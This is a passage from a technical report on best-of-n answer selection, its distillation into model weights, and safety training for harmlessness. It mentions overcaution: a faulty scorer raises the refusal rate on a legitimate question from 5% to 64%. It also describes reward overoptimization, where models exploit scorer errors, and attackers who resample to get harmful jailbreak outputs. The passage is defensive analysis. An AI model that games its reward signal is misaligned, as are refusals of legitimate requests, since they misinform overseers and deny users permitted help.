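| Redraw only after a rejection, on ordinary prompts | 3.2 trillion | 36 million | 3.6 days |
| Check one answer and refuse if it fails | 2 trillion | 57 million | 5.7 days |

For a large service, even frequent retraining would use less compute than best-of-16. A small service with 10,000 queries a day would take 75 days to reach the break-even point with best-of-16, and almost ten years if it redrew only after a rejection.

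The calculation leaves out failed training runs, testing and staff time, which could cost far more than the computation. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers for their dataset at $60,000 or more, and at least ten times that with engineering and computing included. If a training project cost $600,000, the fifteen extra answers in best-of-16 would cost as much after 400 million queries, or 40 days at ten million queries a day, at the price of 20 cents per million tokens that Erdil cites. Labels for the scorer don't affect the comparison much, because both methods need them.

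### Training on the selected answers

A developer can run best-of-n during training and teach the model to write the selected answers itself. Users then get some of the benefit of selection from a single sample.

The simplest version is to sample several answers to each training prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the model on them. Lambert explains that the fine-tuning uses the same loss as ordinary instruction training, which raises the probability of each token in the chosen answers. He lists Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, among the systems that use the method. Developers can apply it before or after reinforcement learning. Lambert calls it one of the least documented methods in the field and says it has no standard implementation.

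Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, try to reproduce the whole distribution of answers that best-of-n would release. This is called distillation. They show that best-of-n is already the exact solution to an RLHF problem. If no two answers tie, the reward for an answer at percentile u is log u, and the weight on the KL penalty is 1/(n − 1). For 16 candidates, that weight is 1/15. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

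exp(15 × log u) = u^15

This is the best-of-16 density derived earlier, up to a constant factor. Drawing more candidates therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty in training.

The logarithm makes this reward much better at discouraging bad answers than at encouraging excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th gains 3.9 points, while moving from the 50th to the 99th gains only 0.7. This imbalance suits a defense against harm if the scorer ranks harmful answers near the bottom.

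Training combines two methods to make the model match the target distribution. Fine-tuning on answers that won best-of-n pushes the model to cover every kind of winning answer, but can leave it writing some poor ones. Rewarding the model's own high-percentile answers concentrates it on good answers, but can make its output too uniform. In a test on news summaries with eight candidates, an equal mixture of the two methods came close to the target by both measures.

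Distilling a large n directly would require a huge number of samples, so BOND does it in stages. Applying best-of-2 to the output of best-of-2 gives the same result as best-of-4. Ten stages give best-of-1,024, although each stage compares only two candidates. Sessa and colleagues report that BOND beat other RLHF algorithms when they used it to train Google's Gemma models. Their tests covered summaries and general performance, so the results do not show how well BOND reduces harm.

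Gui and colleagues proposed BoNBoN the same year, which also distills best-of-n into a model's weights. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that these methods are nearly optimal if users receive a single answer and the goal is win rate. They are not optimal if the operator also runs selection on the trained model.

### Training a model for later selection

If an operator will pick the best of four answers, only one needs to be excellent, so training should favor a model that often produces an excellent answer, even if its typical answer is no better. If an attacker can try four times and keep the most harmful answer, training should concentrate on removing the worst answers.

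Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can handle either case if the developer changes the reward. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to each training prompt and use their scores to convert each new answer's score to a percentile.
2. Transform the percentile to suit the way the system will choose answers.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the transformed reward.

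For a percentile u, they found that a reward of e^(10u) is nearly optimal when the operator picks the best of four answers, and −e^(−10u) is nearly optimal when an attacker picks the worst of four. The table compares these with the reward for distillation, with the best-of-four reward divided by its maximum.

| Percentile of the answer | Distillation | Operator picks best of four | Attacker picks worst of four |
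|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −4.61 | under 0.001 | −0.90 |
| 10th | −2.30 | under 0.001 | −0.37 |
| 50th | −0.69 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 90th | −0.11 | 0.37 | above −0.001 |
| 99th | −0.01 | 0.90 | above −0.001 |

The best-of-four reward barely distinguishes mediocre answers from terrible ones, because the operator is expected to discard both. This is dangerous in a safety system because the reward does nothing to make terrible answers less likely, and users may see them if the scorer misses one or someone runs the model without the selection step. The worst-of-four reward instead gives the model almost no incentive to improve answers that are already above average.

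The researchers trained PaLM-2 S and used a reward model based on the larger PaLM-2 M to judge the results. Compared with the best existing method, the best-of-four reward improved the win rate after selection by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. On harmlessness, they tested single answers and the attacker's case, where the win rate rose by up to 5%, but not selection by the operator. The results therefore support training against repeated attacks, but they don't show whether training for later selection reduces harm. The reward model's judgments matched human labels on harmlessness only 77% of the time.

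### What the trained model inherits from the scorer

A distilled model learns the scorer's mistakes along with its good judgments. In the earlier example of a scorer that always ranks refusals first, best-of-20 raised the refusal rate on a legitimate question from 5% to 64%. A model that perfectly reproduced best-of-20 would refuse just as often with a single draw. Replacing the scorer afterwards would not change that, so the developer would have to retrain the model.

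Adding selection to a distilled model can also strengthen the scorer's errors more than an operator expects. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, but the scorer ranks it above every safe answer:

| System | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Base model, one draw | 0.1% |
| Base model, best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Model distilled from best-of-16, one draw | 1.6% |
| Model distilled from best-of-16, then best-of-16 | 22.6% |

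The last system is equivalent to best-of-256 on the original model, although it draws only 16 candidates per query. The limit of n still applies to each selection step, but the base rate has already risen before the second step. An operator who uses both methods should therefore use different scorers for training and selection, preferably ones that make different mistakes.

Sessa and colleagues recognize part of this risk and warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimization. They conjecture that BOND may resist it better than standard RLHF, because its reward depends only on rank and mainly penalizes bad answers. Neither property would help if the scorer ranked a harmful answer first.

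Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a scorer on each half, and used one scorer to train the model and the other to check it. The two scorers agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training scorer gave the model increasingly inflated scores. They caution that the scorers might share some errors that this test could not reveal.

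Training without a separate scorer does not avoid the problem. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer trains the model directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. With all three, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. With weak KL penalties, quality peaked after a quarter of the training data.

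The smallest model was the most prone to this decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a DPO model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was a poor guide to the quality of its own writing, so a developer could not rely on it to decide when to stop training. The main experiments used summaries judged by GPT-4. Tests on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data showed similar trends.

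### Recent tests on harm

Few recent papers directly compare best-of-n with safety training. In the 2026 tests by Chittepu and colleagues, best-of-n performed best among the methods that don't change the model's weights, and nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model directly on preference data.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence on this comparison. Its method, InferenceGuard, kept every answer within the harm budget on Beaver-7B, which was trained with Safe RLHF, but not on Alpaca-7B. This suggests that search works better on a model that already has safety training. However, the cost model that judged the answers came from the same project that trained Beaver, so it probably favored Beaver.

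Qiu and colleagues compared best-of-n only with other methods that leave the weights unchanged. Other recent papers make related comparisons but don't test best-of-n against safety training. *HARC* (2026), for example, compares several ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a runtime defense, but that defense adjusts the model's internal activations to make it refuse rather than selecting among sampled responses.

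*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) tests defenses on five safety-trained models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters. It compares its method with three others, none of which is best-of-n or further training. The closest to best-of-n is SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the answers are safe, and returns one that agrees with the majority. When an attack succeeds, most of the answers may be harmful, in which case SmoothLLM returns a harmful one.

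The tests also used a low temperature, because the researchers wanted the answer a typical user would get. In that setting, all sixteen candidates would be similar, so selecting the best could not improve much on the first. Safety training can have a similar effect, since Bai and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's output much less varied.

How much selection adds to safety training depends on how the remaining failures are distributed across prompts. Selection can correct rare failures spread across many prompts, but it can't help with prompts that always produce harmful answers.

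Selection could correct the rare lapses that Nguyen and colleagues found in Llama 2. But a strong jailbreak can make nearly every answer harmful, and then the system needs to be able to refuse. Dai and colleagues, whose method relies on training, also recommend checks before and after the model answers. The best evidence for such checks comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which greatly reduced successful attacks on a model that already had safety training by blocking harmful exchanges, without drawing extra candidates.
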